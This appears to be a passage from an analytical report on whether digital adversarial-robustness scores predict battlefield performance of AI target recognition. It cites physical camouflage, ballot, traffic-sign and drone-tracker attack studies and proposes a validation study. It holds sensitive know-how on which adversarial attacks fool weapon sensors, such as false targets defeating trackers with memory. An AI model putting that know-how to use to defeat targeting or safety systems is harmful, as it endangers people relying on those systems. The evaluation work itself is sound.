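In an older Chinese experiment, reported in *Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflages for Image Classifiers* (cited earlier under its Chinese title), Duan, He and colleagues (2024) designed a pattern on a computer to make classifiers label a jeep as a tractor, then covered a physical model of the jeep with it. Several of the team work at PLA army universities. The team designed the pattern against four classifiers at once while varying the viewing angle, distance, light and background, and put no limit on how far the colours could change.

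| Setting | Images | Classifier | Labelled "tractor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated street, bright | 120 views | Inception-v3 | 89.2% |
| Simulated street, dark | 120 views | Inception-v3 | 75.0% |
| Commercial service | 100 images | Clarifai | 42% |
| 3D-printed model on a turntable | 5 videos, about 2,100 frames | Inception-v3 | 58–72% |

Inception-v3 was one of the four classifiers used to design the pattern, so its results apply to an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, unlike the result for Clarifai. On three other classifiers not used in the design, success rates in the simulated street ranged from 49.2 to 86.7 percent in bright light and from 15.8 to 76.7 percent in the dark.

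The pattern's average success rate against Inception-v3 fell only from 82 percent in simulation to about 66 percent on the printed model. The physical test was undemanding, with a phone filming a small model as it turned. But the scoring was strict, because only "tractor" counted as a success. The classifier sometimes labeled the simulated jeep a lawnmower or a plough, and those labels would be just as useless to a weapon meant to target jeeps.

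Newer experiments differ on how much of an attack's effect survives printing. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches cut the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66. The same patches, printed and placed in a real scene, cut it only to 0.90, so less than a quarter of the effect remained. Printing changed the values of 99.34 percent of a patch's pixels on average. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), however, reports success rates that stay high after printing, photography and use in real scenes. The method probably matters a lot, since some attackers allow for the printer's colour errors in advance.

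The most useful recent comparison of digital and physical scores comes from research on voting. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, attacked eight models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They scored every model on digital images, then printed and scanned 500 attacked bubbles for each combination of model and attack. A sheet of paper in a scanner is much easier to control than a tank in a field, but few studies score so many models both digitally and physically.

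The table gives robust accuracy for five of the models under a score attack, which uses the model's confidence, and a transfer attack, which uses a substitute model.

| Model | Score attack, digital | Score attack, printed | Transfer attack, digital | Transfer attack, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.4% | 100% | 93.8% | 60.4% |
| VGG16 | 49.6% | 100% | 82.0% | 56.0% |
| Spiking VGG16 | 45.6% | 100% | 99.6% | 52.2% |
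| CaiT | 50.0% | 89.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Linear SVM | 50.0% | 87.2% | 99.2% | 93.4% |

Under the score attack, ResNet20 failed almost completely in the digital test but had a perfect result in print. A buyer relying on the digital scores would have preferred CaiT and the linear model, the two weakest of the five in print. Under the transfer attack, six of the eight models did worse in print than in the digital test.

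The printed tests differed from the digital ones in two ways besides the medium. Before the printed transfer attack, the team trained its substitute model on printed and scanned ballots, so the attack suited the new conditions. The scanning process also included a network that cleaned each image. Both changes make the results harder to compare but more realistic, since a real attacker would adapt to the printer and a real system might well clean its inputs.

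A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 if they are identical, through about 0 if they are unrelated, to −1 if one reverses the other. Across all eight ballot models, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.3 for the transfer attack and negative for the score attack, so neither digital ranking would have helped much in choosing a model.

### From one image to a track

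Weapons rarely act on a single image. Suppose a tracker needs three correct frames out of five, like the simulated drone described earlier, and the model gets each frame right with a probability of 0.8 while under attack. If the errors are independent, the tracker succeeds with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

If a pattern instead spoils either all five frames or none of them, the tracker succeeds only 80 percent of the time. The frame-by-frame score is 0.8 in both cases, but the tracker fails more than three times as often when the errors occur together.

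Correlated errors can make the digital test rank models in the wrong order. If a second model gets 85 percent of frames right but its errors always occur together, its tracker succeeds 85 percent of the time. The digital test ranks it above the model with independent errors, whose tracker succeeds 94 percent of the time.

Real errors probably fall between these extremes, and closer to the bad one when a weapon approaches in a straight line, because a pattern that works from the left will tend to work in every frame taken from the left. The significance of the 66 percent that Duan and colleagues measured on their printed jeep therefore depends on how the fooled frames were distributed. A tracker might recover between them if they were scattered around the turntable, but if they came in one long run, it would fail every time it approached from that side.

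Some researchers now measure attack success over time. *Fully covered adversarial camouflage against remote sensing* (2025), a study from Harbin Institute of Technology on hiding objects from drone cameras, reports a temporal attack success rate of 84.5 percent in experiments that included physical tests. But *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, finds that work on misleading a car's forecasts of other vehicles' movements shows success in isolated frames without checking whether the effect lasts.

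What a system stores in memory also matters. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from popular brands, using stickers meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, but worked every time in the other two. For one of those two, the original paper had reported a success rate below 20 percent. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

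Part of the explanation is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once. If each attack has a 0.8 probability of working at each of five independent moments, the first succeeds 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of the time, and the second succeeds 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9 percent, of the time. A missile seeker with a similar memory would be hard to evade with camouflage but easy to fool with a false target, even if both attacks scored 80 percent frame by frame.

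### From the model to the whole weapon

An earlier study led by the same laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, tested how attacks affect an entire driving system. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed altered stop signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and fed the resulting detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2 percent against its detector, but none of the attacks made the simulated car run a stop sign.

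The 71.2 percent figure was misleading even as a score for the detector, because it averages over nine distance bands and the detector could not detect even an unaltered stop sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, the published detection rates imply that it missed the unaltered sign about 66 percent of the time, so the pattern accounted for only about five percentage points.

The timing of detection explains the rest. In another of the tests, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, its detector still found the altered sign in 90.4 percent of frames, so the tracker was following the sign before the car had to brake. A missile similarly has a last moment at which it can change course. Camouflage that works at three kilometres but fails at one kilometre gives little protection against a missile that can still turn at one kilometre.

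The result offers only limited reassurance. The simulator dropped detections at random within each distance band, which makes errors more independent than they would be on a road and so helps the tracker. The original attacks were also designed to fool only the detector. When Wang and colleagues redesigned them to target the whole car, the violation rate rose by around 70 percent (presumably percentage points, since it had been zero).

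Parts of the system outside the model can also fail on their own or prevent a failure. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) studies the software that brakes or steers a car to avoid a crash when an attacker uses objects to mislead the car's laser sensor. It finds that testing perception accuracy alone can miss weaknesses in this software, and that building simple safeguards into it reduces failures without any change to the perception model. Two weapons with the same recognition software and the same robust accuracy could therefore behave quite differently under attack.

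*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, in which the vehicle's actions change what its sensors see next. A drone that circles back to check a doubtful target sees it from a second angle, which a test on stored images would leave out.

### From the weapon to the mission

The last step, the effect on the mission, has the least evidence. Chen's wargame extended to mission outcomes but did not include an attack on a real model. Whether an error matters also depends heavily on circumstances. For cars, according to the SoK review, a false track leads to a crash or hard braking only if it is close enough to affect the car's path.

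A crew can lessen or worsen the effect of an adversarial attack. An operator who knows that a tank is in the area may ignore the false label "bus", while a tired operator watching 40 screens may accept it. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report to the US Air Force on testing AI, found that the effect of adversarial attacks on people and AI working together was poorly understood.

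Sending more drones does not necessarily help. Suppose a pattern hides a launcher from a drone 80 percent of the time. Four drones with unrelated errors would find the launcher about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Four drones that run identical software and come from the same direction might do hardly better than the 20 percent that one drone achieves. A digital test of the detection model gives the same result for both groups, so a mission planner also needs to know how varied the software in the force is.

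### Too pessimistic and too optimistic

A digital score understates a weapon's battlefield performance when the attack used in the test would fail in the field. The enemy may lack access to the model, the pattern may stop working once it is painted on and exposed to weather, or the tracker may keep following the target despite the errors. A board that doesn't allow for this could reject a useful weapon.

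The score overstates battlefield performance when the enemy uses a method outside the test's limits. Duan and colleagues let their colours change without limit, so a model that passed a test with small pixel changes could still fail against their jeep. *Banshee* (2026) attacks drones that follow a target by camera. It disturbs the device that keeps the camera steady, and a limit on pixel changes does not describe that kind of attack. On average, the trackers switched to the wrong target in 75.0 percent of cases. Trackers designed to be more robust often switched more readily, because they held on to a corrupted track when they should have dropped it.

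The National Academies committee described both errors. It judged that much of the research assumes the attacker has free access to the model, which ordinary protections on Air Force systems should make unlikely. It also found that benchmark data sets are inadequate for simulating attacks in operations, and that defences built against known attacks do not work against new ones. The committee still saw some risk from academic attacks, since an enemy can develop them on an accessible model and transfer them to a protected one. But it warned that ordinary hacking of the surrounding software and networks may be the larger risk.

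Digital scores can understate one model's field performance and overstate another's, and these errors do not cancel out when a board has to choose between the two. Suppose model A has a robust accuracy of 30 percent in digital tests but gets 85 percent of targets right in the field, because bad light washes out the adversarial patterns. Model B scores 80 percent in digital tests but 40 percent in the field, because the enemy disturbs its camera. The average digital score, 55 percent, is close to the average field result of about 63 percent, but a board relying on the digital scores would buy model B, which performs worse in the field.

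A measured score is therefore an upper limit on robustness only for attacks within the test's budget. Battlefield results can be higher or lower than the score.

### What Chinese reviewers say about test conditions

Specialists in automatic target recognition faced this problem long before adversarial examples. He and colleagues recall that systems of the 1980s and 1990s compared targets with stored templates, which engineers had recorded with targets in a standard state. Real targets often looked different, and the systems were not very practical.

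The same review takes up a useful distinction between operating conditions and test conditions from MSTAR, the American radar programme that also produced the well-known image collection. Operating conditions are everything the system will meet in use, and test conditions are only a subset. Evaluators divide the operating conditions into standard ones, which supply the training data, and extended ones, which differ in, for example, target type, background or sensor angle. They keep the extended data from the developer and use it for the test. A system that does well has shown that it can handle some conditions beyond those it was trained on.

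He and colleagues suggest that as test conditions come closer to operating conditions, test results can stand in for real effectiveness. This is reasonable for weather and terrain, which do not respond to the weapon, but less so for an enemy, who will look for conditions the tester did not include. Withholding the test data stops a developer from training for the test, but it does not make the data resemble next year's camouflage. He and colleagues themselves doubt that black-box testing can ever fully establish trust in an algorithm, and they hope that analysis of its internal workings will help.

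Two Chinese reviews from 2026 make similar complaints about civilian systems. In one, on AI resilience, Li and colleagues write that most evaluations use algorithm-level measures such as accuracy and attack success rate, which are valid only in the laboratory and only for one aspect of resilience at a time. They want tests that range from the algorithm to the whole system, combine several disturbances and include attackers who adapt. Testing against adaptive attackers is at least as necessary for weapons as for civilian systems.

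Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of deep neural networks in engineering systems*, cited earlier under its Chinese title, criticise the budgets themselves, because much of the theory concerns changes that a norm can measure, usually small ones. Real systems also have to cope with dropped camera frames, unsynchronised clocks, bad weather and misleading information. They cite work in which sunlight, headlights or a torch, from particular directions, made models misread traffic signs. They also warn that when a system processes a sequence of inputs, robustness may get worse as errors pass from one stage to the next. In the driving simulator, the tracker absorbed the errors instead, so a board cannot assume that the rest of the system will help.

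They add that 95 percent accuracy is excellent for an ordinary application, while aerospace and self-driving systems often need more than 99.9999 percent. Supporting the higher figure at 95 percent confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. No test range could run that many, so testers must keep using digital tests for rare failures, which makes it more important to know how far to trust those tests.

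### A study that could settle the matter

The direct way to measure predictive validity is to score many systems digitally, test the same systems on a range, and compare the two rankings. The comparison needs many systems because rankings of only a few can agree by chance. If the two rankings were unrelated, a study of eight systems would still show a rank correlation of at least 0.64 about one time in 20. With 20 systems, that threshold falls to about 0.38. The correlation of 0.3 in the ballot study could easily be due to chance.

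The 20 systems should include ordinary and hardened models from several developers. If they were all about equally robust, even a good test would rank them almost at random. The researchers should test each system against digital attacks at several strengths. They should then publish or seal the ranking before the range trials begin, so that nobody can later pick the attack strength that gives the most favorable result.

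On the range, every system would face two kinds of attack. In the first, testers would print the patterns from the digital test and put them on vehicles. In the second, a separate team would have a fixed amount of time and money to use any method, including paint, decoys, lighting or interference with the sensor. This team would see its results after each round and try again. Testers would also run unmarked vehicles and vehicles with random patterns to measure how much of any failure came from the attack.

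Using both attacks would help explain a bad result. If the digital ranking matched the results for printed patterns but not those for the free team, the problem would be that the budget left out the enemy's choices. If it matched neither, the scores probably did not carry over from data to physical objects. The researchers should also record every frame, track, weapon decision and mission outcome so that they can see where the forecast failed.

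The comparison also needs clean accuracy as a baseline, because it is easy to measure and a better model may do better on every test. If clean accuracy predicted the range ranking as well as robust accuracy did, the board would have learned nothing new from the attack test.

With 30 runs for each of the 20 systems under each kind of attack, such a study would need 1,200 runs, or 60 days at 20 runs a day, not counting runs with unmarked vehicles. Even with 30 runs, a system that succeeds half the time could easily score anywhere from about 32 to 68 percent, which would make the ranking less reliable and the digital test seem less predictive than it is. For the printed patterns, researchers could save time by filming each vehicle once and running all 20 models on the same video. They could not do this for the free team, which would tailor its attack to each system, or for drones that choose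 their own route.

A high correlation would justify using digital scores to decide which systems to send to the range, but not to set a pass mark, because the two rankings can agree perfectly even if every system scores 30 points lower in the field. The correlation would also apply only to the type of system tested and to the attackers of that year.

No public Chinese study of this kind has come to light. Duan and colleagues rank several classifiers in simulation but report turntable results only for Inception-v3, so there is no physical ranking to compare. The PLA may have done the research without publishing it. It may also already have some of the data, because He and colleagues describe a typical development cycle in which an algorithm goes through laboratory tests and later field tests. An institute with access to those records could easily compare old laboratory rankings with old field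 rankings, although few of the field tests are likely to have included an opponent trying to fool the software.
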